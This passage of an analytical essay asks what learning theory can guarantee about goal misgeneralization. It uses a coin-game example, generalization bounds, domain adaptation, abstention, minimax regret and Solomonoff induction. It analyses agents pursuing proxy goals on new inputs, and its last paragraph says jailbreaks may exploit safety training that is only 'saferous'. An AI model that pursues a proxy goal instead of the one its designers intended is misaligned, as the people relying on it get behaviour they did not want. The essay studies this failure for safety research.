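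Wilson argues on this basis that deep learning never required a new theory of generalization. Designers can use a very flexible class instead of a restricted one, as long as training has a soft preference for some solutions over others that fit equally well. To get a bound, they train the network by any method, measure its error on the training data, compress the network, and enter the size of the compressed file in the formula. Since n bits correspond to a prior of roughly 2^(−n), a network that compresses well gets a good bound, however many parameters it has. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, compared with 90 percent for random guessing.

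Ebtekar and colleagues are more cautious and consider it still unclear whether these explanations apply to the networks people use in practice. A small class keeps the training error close to the true error, but both may be high. A soft preference over a universal class allows a good fit to any data, but the bound is useful only if the preference happens to suit the problem. In their view, theory can provably prevent one of these two failures but not both. Wilson's argument doesn't really conflict with this, because a compression bound shows, after training, that a network generalizes, but doesn't explain why training found a compressible network that fits the data.

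### Bounds for language models

The task is harder for language models because they have billions of parameters. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for them in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). They used a form of LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA alone, the bound on how often the model's top guess at the next token (a word or piece of a word) is wrong was still vacuous. Restricting the added parameters to a low-dimensional subspace made them compressible enough for a non-vacuous bound.

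These bounds treated each document as one data point. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) used each token as a data point instead, which makes the sample far larger. The proof has to account for the dependence between tokens in the same document.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an idea of how tight such bounds are. It measures complexity by roughly ten thousand internal features instead of about a billion parameters, and states loss in bits per token. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had a measured loss of 7.37 bits, compared with 15.6 for random guessing. The bound on its loss was 14.84 bits with a calibration set of 200,000, slightly better than guessing, but 20.11 bits with 32,000, which is worse than guessing and therefore vacuous. The larger Gemma-2B had a measured loss of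 about 6.4 bits and bounds of 13.60 and 15.42 bits, both below the 18.0 bits for random guessing.

The most relevant result for learned goals comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, without limiting its size. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher using very few trainable numbers, and rounded each of these to one of five values. On average, the student was 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher and kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's performance. The student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percent higher than the original model's accuracy and within 6 to 11 percent of the student's measured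 accuracy.

The training sets contained about 439,000 to 2.5 million tasks. They had to be this large because the main penalty in the formula grows as the number of tasks falls. If the change to the model takes 6,000 bits and there are 450,000 tasks with 64 sampled answers each, the penalty is about 7.7 percentage points. With a tenth as many tasks, it would be about 24 points.

The bound depends on the final model's prior probability and its measured score, not on the procedure that produced it. It can therefore cover a different score from the one used in training. For the database tasks, training used rewards of 1, 0 and −1, but Zhu and colleagues bounded plain accuracy. Designers could likewise bound how often a system achieves the intended goal on the training distribution, even if they rewarded something slightly different, provided they can score the intended goal on the sample.

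These results show that learning theory can be useful for large networks. But they apply to heavily compressed models, and Zhu and colleagues note that nobody has shown that the much larger models people often deploy can be compressed in the same way without losing reward. Tighter bounds would make little difference in the coin game anyway, because both policies already have the lowest possible error.

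### Does learning theory favour simple hypotheses?

Many textbooks present these results as support for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. If that were right, the theory might at least show which of two equally successful policies to expect or prefer. The argument goes back to a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. They proved that an algorithm is a PAC learner if it always finds a hypothesis that fits the data and has a sufficiently short description. Few hypotheses have short descriptions, so one that fits a large sample is unlikely to do so by luck.

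Daniel Herrmann objected that the proof relies only on the hypotheses being few, not on their being simple. His *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) proves a very similar theorem that, read in the same way, would justify preferring more complex hypotheses. A learner that considers only a fixed number of very complex hypotheses gets the same bound as one that considers the same number of simple ones. Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* gives an example in which all possible rules are numbered, and a learner with n data points considers only those whose numbers are primes up to n. Most of these rules have large numbers and so are long, but there are only about n/ln n of them. The chance that any of them has no training errors but a true error of q or more is at most n(1 − q)^n / ln n, which goes to zero as n grows.

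Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that Herrmann's complex counterpart is not well defined. Descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no most complex hypotheses to start from. But a learner can start from the shortest descriptions, and if it keeps raising its limit on length, it will eventually consider the correct hypothesis, if the language can express it. A learner restricted to an arbitrary set of hypotheses may never consider it. This is a good reason to search from simple to complex when one knows little about the problem. Keinath-Esmail and Louis describe this advantage as pragmatic, and agree with Herrmann that it doesn't make simple hypotheses more likely to be true.

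Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* defends a more limited version of the razor, in which simplicity is a property of hypothesis classes, measured by VC dimension, and not of single hypotheses. Unlike the length of a description, the VC dimension of a class doesn't depend on the language used to describe its hypotheses. The paper argues that anyone who wants a strong guarantee of finding nearly the best hypothesis in a class has to choose a class with a low VC dimension. Like the justification that Sterkenburg and Grünwald gave for standard algorithms, this one is relative to the class, so prior knowledge has to limit how simple the class can be.

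Modern networks are hardly simple classes, so Sterkenburg's 2026 paper of the same title extends the argument to regularization, the practice of accepting a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. The learner works with a sequence of classes of increasing VC dimension and minimizes the sample error plus a penalty that grows along the sequence. Sterkenburg argues that this is not circular, because favoring simplicity is a good bet whether or not the truth is simple. The learner gains a lot if a good hypothesis appears early in the sequence and loses little if none does. With 100 nested classes whose VC dimensions run from 1 to 100, the error term for the 25th class is little more than half of what it would be without the penalty, while for the 100th class it is only about 2 percent larger.

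I find no reason here to expect one goal over the other, and neither the classes nor their order comes from the theory.

### The premise that fails

The 0.74 percent bound depends on four assumptions: the designers fix the class before training, the generator draws the levels independently, the error measures what the designers care about, and new levels come from the same distribution as the training levels. The first three hold in the coin game, but a level with the coin on a ledge violates the fourth.

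Independence can also hold in reinforcement learning, even though an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Zhu and colleagues treat a whole episode as a function of the task, the model and random noise that doesn't depend on the model. The tasks are still drawn independently. Levels in the coin game are similar, since the generator draws them without regard to the policy.

When the last premise fails, the proof no longer applies, and Sterkenburg notes in the 2026 paper that a change in distribution also threatens the definition of true error. True error is an average over the levels that the generator produces. If the generator never produces a ledge, a policy's behaviour on ledges can change in any way without altering its sample error or its true error. No bound on true error, however tight, can then limit what the policy does there. Zhu and colleagues state the same restriction for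 their own bounds, which do not hold in a new domain without labelled data from it. A guarantee for the level with the ledge would need a further premise connecting that level to the training levels.

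## What learning theory can guarantee when the inputs change

Deployment is the use of a system after training. If the deployment levels follow a different distribution from the training levels, a guarantee about them requires an assumption that connects the two distributions. The simplest assumption is that every kind of deployment level also occurs in training, though perhaps much less often.

### When the new levels are rare in training

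Suppose the generator puts the coin on a ledge in 0.1 percent of training levels, and all the deployment levels are of this kind. A policy that misses the coin on every ledge has a true error of at least 0.1 percent on the training distribution, and one that misses it on half the ledges has at least 0.05 percent. A policy's deployment error is therefore at most 1,000 times its true error in training.

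The same reasoning applies whenever no level is more than r times as probable in deployment as in training. Together, the levels where a policy fails are then at most r times as probable in deployment, so its error grows by at most a factor of r.

This factor can make a good bound useless. With 10,000 training levels and 2^100 policies, a policy with no training errors had a true error of at most 0.74 percent. Multiplying that bound by 1,000 gives 740 percent. To guarantee a deployment error of at most 1 percent, the designers need a true error of at most 0.001 percent on the training distribution. That takes 73.9/0.00001, or about 7.4 million levels, whereas 10,000 would be more than enough if the distribution did not change.

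| Share of ledge levels in training | Largest factor | Training levels needed for 1% deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 7,400 |
| 10% | 10 | 74,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 740,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.4 million |
| 0 | no limit | no number is enough |

About 7,400 of the 7.4 million levels have a ledge. If the designers can produce ledge levels on purpose, they can train on that many ledge levels and nothing else.

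The bound is pessimistic for "go to the wall". A sample of 10,000 levels contains about ten ledges on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 22,000, so a learner that accepts only policies with a perfect training record will almost certainly reject this one. But the bound must also hold for every other policy in the class, including any that handle the ledges in the sample and fail on most others. Real training also doesn't require a perfect record, and "go to the wall" earns 99.9 percent of the available reward.

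If the share of ledge levels is zero, no finite factor connects the two errors, so more training levels don't help.

### A bound for inputs that never occur in training

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) proved a bound that doesn't require the training distribution to cover the new inputs. They had in mind problems such as adapting a spam filter trained on one group's email to a new user. In their theory, a domain is a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right answer for each input. The answers are yes or no, so for the coin game we ask whether the figure should climb to a ledge before it gets to the wall. The right answer is no in every training level and yes in every deployment level. "Go to the wall" always gives the answer no, while "go to the coin" gives yes exactly when the coin is on a ledge.

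For every hypothesis h in the class, the bound is

deployment error of h ≤ training error of h + ½d + λ

Training error here means the true error on the training distribution. The second term, ½d, measures how much the two distributions differ relative to the hypothesis class. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in the class, between how often the pair disagrees in training and how often it disagrees in deployment. The last term, λ (lambda), is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of training and deployment errors that any single hypothesis in the class achieves.

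The proof compares h with h*, the hypothesis with the lowest combined error in training and deployment. In deployment, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in deployment than in training, and in training they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The deployment error of h is therefore at most its training error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s training and deployment errors.

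Designers can estimate ½d using unlabelled inputs from both domains, and the estimate becomes reliable as the samples grow if the class has a finite VC dimension. They can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the right answers in deployment.

In the coin game, both policies have a training error of zero. They never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment, so ½d has its maximum value of 1 and the bound on deployment error is 100 percent. The best joint error is zero because "go to the coin" succeeds everywhere, which shows that the class contains a policy with the intended goal but not that training found it.

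Now suppose the class contains only policies that run under every ledge without climbing. No two of them disagree about whether to climb, so ½d, the measured difference between the two sets of levels, is zero. The best joint error, λ, is now 1 if the designers want the coin and 0 if they want the figure to go to the wall. Nothing in the training data or the unlabelled deployment levels distinguishes these cases. To calculate λ, the designers would have to know whether the goal these policies pursue on the ledge level is the intended one, which is what they hoped to learn from the theory.

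This matters for a popular family of methods that train a network to form internal features with the same distribution in both domains, which makes ½d small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the joint error for any such method. A network in the coin game could make the two domains look alike by discarding the coin's position, but then no policy that relied on its features could find the coin on a ledge. The CoinRun agent that Trinh and colleagues studied may have had features like these without being trained by such a method, since its features appeared not to capture the coin at all.

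### Impossibility results

One might hope that a cleverer learner could avoid these terms by studying the unlabelled deployment inputs before choosing a hypothesis. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that no learner can do this in general. They considered three assumptions:

- The two distributions of inputs look similar to the hypothesis class, so ½d is small.
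- Some hypothesis in the class does well in both domains, so λ is small.
- Only the inputs change, and the right answer for any given input stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift.

The first two assumptions together are enough for learning, but covariate shift with only one of the others is not. Whichever one it is, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a task on which the learner has at least a 50 percent chance of being wrong on at least half of the deployment inputs.

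The coin game shows why covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. Two teams of designers could give the learner the same training levels, rewards and unlabelled ledge levels, even if one team wants the coin and the other wants the figure to run straight to the wall. Nothing in the data would then distinguish the teams. On each ledge level, the right answer is yes for one team and no for the other, so the learner's error rates for the two teams add up to 100 percent. It must therefore be wrong on at least half of the ledge levels for one of them. Covariate shift still holds because each team's goal stays the same throughout, and λ is zero for both.

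For the other combination, the researchers used evenly spaced points on a line. The odd-numbered points occur only in training, where the answer is always no, and the even-numbered points occur only in deployment, where it is always yes. Covariate shift holds because no point occurs in both domains. The two sets are so closely interleaved that dividing the line at a threshold barely distinguishes them. A learner limited to such thresholds learns to answer no and gets nearly every deployment point wrong. Here ½d is tiny and λ is close to 1, the reverse of the coin game.

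A common remedy for changed inputs is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the deployment inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues constructed two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs. With large samples, reweighting reduces the error from 100 percent to almost zero in one task and raises it from almost zero to nearly 100 percent in the other. If the coin game has no ledges in training, there are also no examples with ledges to give more weight to.

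Some stronger assumptions make learning possible, but it can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that the total number required can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related. In some settings, however, most of these examples can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

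The most recent improvement removes a different term from the bound, the lowest training error in the class. That term appears alongside λ and a measure of how much the inputs have changed because the standard method picks a hypothesis whose training error is close to the lowest. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes it by changing the learner's goal. For every hypothesis f in the class, the learner's answers on deployment inputs should differ from f's at most slightly more often than f is wrong in training.

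The learner can't achieve this goal in the coin game. "Go to the coin" and "go to the wall" are never wrong in training, so the learner would have to agree with both on the ledge levels, where they give opposite answers. The best it can do is choose at random, so that it disagrees with each rule half of the time. Stavropoulos also keeps λ in the bound, because λ is unavoidable in the worst case and generally can't be estimated without correct answers from deployment.

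### Learners that may refuse to answer

The impossibility results apply to learners that must classify every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) studies learners that can abstain. The learner receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution or be chosen by an adversary. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and abstains on all other inputs. The guarantee limits how often the learner gives a wrong answer on the test distribution and how often it abstains on the training distribution. Without the second limit, a learner could satisfy the guarantee by always abstaining.

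Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It picks a hypothesis h that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. It searches the class for another hypothesis that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs it would still answer.
3. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no remaining hypothesis disagrees with h on more than a small share ε of the test inputs.

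The proof assumes that the class contains the correct hypothesis, which makes no training errors and so always agrees with h on the training examples. If h still gave wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, the correct hypothesis would disagree with h on those inputs, and the search would have continued. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

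In the coin game, Rejectron might start with "go to the wall". It would then find "go to the coin", which agrees with the first goal on every training level but disagrees on every ledge level, so Rejectron would abstain on all the ledge levels. Starting with "go to the coin" would give the same result, because Rejectron only checks where the candidates differ, not which one is right. Abstaining prevents the agent from pursuing the wrong goal on a ledge, but also from collecting the coin there.

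The theorem therefore doesn't limit how often the learner abstains in deployment. If some inputs are at most r times as probable in deployment as in training, the earlier argument shows that the learner abstains on them at most r times as often as it did in training. It may have to abstain on every input that training never produces.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. For a class of VC dimension d and n examples of each kind, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's wrong answers have a rate of at most 2ε* on the test distribution and its abstentions have a rate of at most ε* on the training distribution, where

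ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With d = 100 and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing at most 1 percent wrong answers takes about 670 million training levels and as many unlabelled test levels. The constants in the bound are probably larger than necessary, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, which shows that the square root is unavoidable for some classes. Learning with an arbitrary test distribution is therefore harder than ordinary learning, where the error can shrink roughly in proportion to d/n.

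According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), guarantees of this kind provably require unlabelled test inputs. An adversary who finds a single error can repeat it throughout the test set. Each copy may look normal, so the problem can be detected only by examining the whole set. Goldwasser and colleagues tried a related algorithm, which uses no labels, on handwritten letters. They trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. The algorithm mostly abstained on capitals, and the classifier was highly accurate on the letters where the algorithm did not abstain.

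This approach is harder to apply to a large neural network. If a class is rich enough to fit any labels, it contains a hypothesis that agrees with h on all the training examples and disagrees with it on every new input. Rejectron would then abstain on every new input, including ordinary levels from the training generator. A useful version would have to exclude contrived alternatives and keep plausible ones such as "go to the coin", so it would again need an inductive bias that suits the problem.

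### Tests for harmful shift

A learner can also accept or reject a whole test set at once. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) set two requirements for such a learner, each of which must hold with high probability. Soundness requires that if the learner accepts, its classifier has low error on the test distribution. Completeness requires that the learner accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

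One of their methods compares simple statistics of the training and test inputs, such as averages, variances and averages of products. If these differ too much, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. Another method finds the hypotheses compatible with the training data and checks that few test inputs fall where those hypotheses disagree.

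The main advance was in computing time. All known algorithms for computing distances such as ½d take exponential time, even for halfspaces, which are rules that answer yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. Klivans and colleagues found much faster tests for halfspaces, decision trees and some other classes. They assumed nothing about the test distribution, but had to assume that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions). For still other classes, they proved that any such test must take far longer than ordinary learning. When no hypothesis is right in both domains, the error guarantee must include a term proportional to λ.

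A sound test would have to reject the ledge levels in the coin game. If the learner accepted them, any policy it returned would be wrong at least half the time for either the coin team or the wall team.

Two papers from May 2026 extended these results. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that if the training inputs can have any distribution, rejecting whole test sets is computationally equivalent to abstaining on single inputs. A learner that rejects a test set has detected some difference between it and the training inputs. Their method turns this into a weak way of telling single test inputs from training inputs, then strengthens it by dividing the inputs into regions. The final learner abstains in the regions where test inputs greatly outnumber training inputs.

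The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions on the training distribution, testing for harmful shift with halfspaces is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning logical formulas. But Klivans, Patel and colleagues found an efficient method for halfspaces that works if the learner can obtain correct labels for inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

The second paper, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), studies tolerant tests, which should not reject a test set because of a small, harmless shift. It shows that such tests are possible under a weaker condition on how well polynomials approximate the hypotheses.

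### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abstaining prevents the agent from pursuing the wrong goal, but designers usually want it to pursue the intended one. To do so, the agent needs information about what they want on levels where the candidate goals differ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how to use such levels most effectively when they are very rare in training.

Standard reinforcement learning approximately maximizes expected value, the average reward over a fixed distribution of levels. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide the shortfall from the maximum into three parts: the network may be unable to represent the best policy, the training data are a limited sample, and the algorithm may stop before it finds the best policy available. They argue that none of these parts is ever zero in practice.

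Suppose, then, that training can end with any policy whose expected reward is within 0.1 percentage points of the best possible. If 0.1 percent of the training levels have ledges, that policy could be "go to the wall." Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the tolerance, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and does badly on the intended one. The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but not that it is likely. "Go to the coin" is also within the tolerance, and the theorem does not model the inductive bias that would determine which one training produces.

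Their alternative is to minimize the maximum expected regret. A policy's regret on a level is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that level would. For each policy, an adversary chooses the distribution of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret, and training searches for a policy for which this maximum is as low as possible.

"Go to the coin" has a regret of zero on every level. "Go to the wall" has a regret of 1 on ledge levels, and the adversary can choose those levels every time, so a training method with a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points would never accept it. In general, if the agent can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible on all of them. The lowest achievable maximum regret is then zero, so every policy that training accepts has an expected regret within the tolerance on any distribution over the available levels, including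 the deployment distribution. The factor of 1,000 disappears because the adversary isn't limited to the frequencies in the training distribution.

The guarantee weakens gradually if its conditions hold only roughly. If the adversary doesn't find the worst levels, the bound gets worse in proportion to how far the adversary falls short. If the agent can't observe everything about its level, the bound must also include the regret that no policy could avoid.

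Regret is a better objective for the adversary than low reward. An adversary that minimized reward could choose levels where the coin is out of reach. Every policy earns nothing there, so training on those levels wouldn't favour the coin over the wall. Regret on these levels is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them.

### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple mazes. In the first, a mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most training levels of the third maze have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for themselves wastes time collecting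 more than it needs.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 percent, with 0 and 100 percent for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels. They compared standard training on a fixed distribution with two methods that approximate minimax regret. These two methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. The more advanced method, ACCEL, also randomly changes stored levels to produce similar ones.

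With standard training, the agents pursued the proxy goal in the corner maze and the key maze until levels that distinguished it from the intended goal made up about 10 percent of training. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this, and in the earlier CoinRun experiment 2 percent was enough. Neither the density ratio nor the theorem about expected value predicts these differences, which presumably depend on how easily the network learns each goal.

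The regret-based methods generally did better. In the corner maze, all of them learned the intended goal when 1 percent of the generated levels were distinguishing, and some learned it with fewer. They worked largely as the theory suggests, by selecting distinguishing levels far more often than the generator produced them.

The results also depended on how well the method could estimate regret, which requires knowing the best possible reward on a level. The researchers calculated that reward exactly, which is possible in a small maze, and also estimated it from the highest reward the agent had earned on that level. With exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. With estimates, it did worse than standard training in the key maze. Agents rarely earned a high reward by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates were too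 low and the adversary failed to select the levels that mattered.

When the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to select. In the main experiments, ACCEL's random changes never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could create distinguishing levels, such as moving the cheese, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original distribution had none.

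To use this method, designers don't have to know the proxy goal in advance or recognize the levels that reveal it. But their generator has to be able to produce those levels, and the reward has to be correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases. If the generator in the coin game can only put the coin at the wall, "go to the coin" and "go to the wall" both have zero regret on every level it can produce, so minimax regret is no better than ordinary training at separating them.

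## What a simplicity prior predicts on new inputs

Ambiguous training levels don't change the odds between "go to the coin" and "go to the wall", so a Bayesian prediction for the ledge depends on the prior. The usual proposal is a simplicity prior, whose most general form comes from the theory of computation.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff induction

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them. A million random bits almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, since hardly any such string has a much shorter program. No algorithm can compute this number for every object, because no algorithm can tell in general whether a program will ever finish.

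In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using all programs at once to make predictions, and Leonid Levin later made the idea mathematically rigorous. The method uses a universal computer, which can run any program, and feeds it random bits as its program. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves its weight. To predict the next symbol, Solomonoff induction keeps the programs whose output matches the data so far and, for each possible next symbol, adds up the weights of the programs that produce it.

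Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present Solomonoff's method as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. They argue that it essentially solves the problem of induction.

### A bound on total loss

In the main argument for such mixtures, each hypothesis is an expert that gives probabilities for what comes next. If an expert gave probability p to what then happened, its log loss is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and about 10 bits when p is 1/1,000. Over a sequence x, the losses add up to log₂(1/ν(x)), where ν(x) is the probability the expert gave to the whole sequence.

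A Bayesian learner with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on gives the sequence the probability

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

None of these terms is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢνᵢ(x) for every expert i. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of expert i + log₂(1/wᵢ)

If an expert's weight is 2^(−L), where L is the length of its program in bits, the last term is L. Unlike a PAC guarantee, the bound doesn't require independent samples or a fixed distribution, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the sequence.

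### The coin game in bits

Suppose "go to the wall" takes 10 bits in some language and "go to the coin" takes 14. The prior odds are 2⁴ to 1, or 16 to 1, in favour of the wall. If these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that the figure climbs to the ledge is 1/17, or about 6 percent.

One informative level can reverse these odds. Suppose the designers add a level with a ledge, where the feedback is 100 times as probable under the coin goal as under the wall goal. The odds become 100 to 16 in favour of the coin. A change of language can also reverse the odds. In a language with a built-in command for finding coins, "go to the coin" might take 9 bits instead of 14, which makes it twice as probable as "go to the wall".

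| What the learner has | Odds, wall to coin | Probability of going to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ambiguous levels | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 1 million ambiguous levels | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| Ambiguous levels and one informative level | 16 to 100 | 86% |
| Ambiguous levels and the other language | 1 to 2 | 67% |

Bayesian induction makes a definite prediction about new inputs, while learning theory does not. But unless the model has an informative level, that prediction comes entirely from the prior, so it is only as good as the reasons for measuring simplicity in one language rather than another.

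### Dependence on the language

The invariance theorem, the usual defense of Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't rule out the reversed prediction for the ledge. A universal language can run programs from any other language through an interpreter, so changing the language changes the complexity of any object by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. This constant is negligible relative to the total complexity of long sequences, but it can easily exceed the 5 bits that were enough to reverse the prediction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that for any given sequence, one can choose two languages in which its complexity differs by as much as one likes.

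More data does not necessarily make predictors in different languages agree on new inputs. If a computable process generates the data, Solomonoff predictors in all languages almost certainly converge on the correct probabilities, but this guarantee covers only the data that the process generates. If it never generates a ledge, two predictors that agree on the training levels can still disagree about the ledge forever.

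The problem is worse for agents, because their actions affect what they learn. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that has a universal prior over all computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI do almost anything. For an agent with a fixed lifetime, one such choice makes every action look equally good.

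Their other construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always running to the wall. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward if the agent deviates. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment predicts the same observations as the ordinary mixture of environments, so its posterior probability never falls. In one version that probability stays at 99 percent, and the agent deviates only if it expects an average reward of 0.01 or less from continuing, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never tries the ledge, so it never learns that deviating would not have ended its rewards.

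One might try to exclude such priors by requiring a natural description language. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), considers defining "natural" as having a short translation to or from some reference machine, but this only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Does simplicity do any work?

Sterkenburg questions whether the success of Solomonoff induction has much to do with simplicity. The method is reliable in the long run because its mixture gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and any positive weights would do. Swapping the weights of "go to the wall" and "go to the coin" would reverse the prediction for the ledge but preserve this reliability. Any prior can also be described as a simplicity prior, by choosing a code with short descriptions for whatever the prior makes probable.

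A second objection is that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963. For any computable method, one can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit that the method gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction, but only because Solomonoff induction is not computable.

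Practical versions therefore have to be approximations, which lose the reliability of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor is an approximation of Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine and limits on its computation. The advice to approximate Solomonoff induction thus excludes almost nothing. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth argues that advocates' answers to the two objections can't be combined. They answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that different priors converge, and the charge of incomputability by pointing to approximations, but computable approximations don't always converge with one another.

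### Accessibility instead of simplicity

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the description language, and they ask which predictors a learner could reach from its own position rather than which are simplest in an absolute sense. Information is accessible if the learner can retrieve it with a short string. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who has a copy. Similarly, a computer with an internet connection can download a language model with a short command, but it can't get next year's share prices that way.

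A learner's information vantage point is everything it can draw on, modelled as a universal computer with a store of background data, q. Solomonoff induction then gives more weight to programs that are short given q. In the modulo-19 example, after a single observation, a learner can easily select the function that returns its input, but it needs information equivalent to all three observations to single out the contrived alternative.

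This makes the 5-bit change of language less arbitrary. If a learner has the designers' manual, and the manual includes an instruction to collect the coin, then "go to the coin" has a short description for that learner.

Their regret theorem compares this predictor with any rival program p. Regret here is the predictor's total log loss on the data x minus the rival's:

regret ≤ I(p : x) + a constant

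I(p : x) is the number of bits that Solomonoff induction would save on x if it could read p in addition to q, so it measures what p contains about x beyond what is in q. The proof starts with a universal predictor that can read p. It can run p, so its loss exceeds the rival's by at most a constant. Giving it q as well adds at most another constant, because it can ignore q. The rival therefore beats the predictor with access to both by at most a constant, and that predictor saves exactly I(p : x) bits by reading p.

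So a rival can win by a large margin only if its code already contains information about the data, such as a copy of the answers. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short program can't reliably create such information, even with random numbers. On average, its output contains at most about as many bits of information about the data as there are bits in the program. They conclude that no predictor a learner could realistically build would do substantially better overall.

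This is a better defence than an appeal to simplicity because it gives a reason to accept the bias. But it doesn't settle the coin game, because only 4 bits separate the two goals in the example and the theorem holds only up to an additive constant. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a suitable reference computer can keep such constants small, but the theorem still allows a difference of a few bits, so a rival that always bets on the coin needs only that much luck.

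The theorem is also about what a learner should do, given its vantage point, but predicting what a trained network will do requires knowing which goals are accessible to that network. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that an untrained network's vantage point might consist of common computing operations, and that a pretrained network's might include its training data or its weights. These suggestions are a reasonable start, but they don't give a length in bits for either goal.

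The approach may be more useful for diagnosing errors. Some image classifiers tell water birds from land birds by whether the background contains water. If universal induction would make the same mistake with the same information, a better general-purpose algorithm won't fix it, and the designers need to supply more data or assumptions. The same test applies to an agent that runs under the ledge. Ebtekar and colleagues also describe a counterpart of "grue" for safety training. A response is "saferous" if it is safe under some condition that held throughout training and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in training is therefore also saferous, so training on one is training on the other. They suggest that most jailbreaks of language models work by breaking such a condition.

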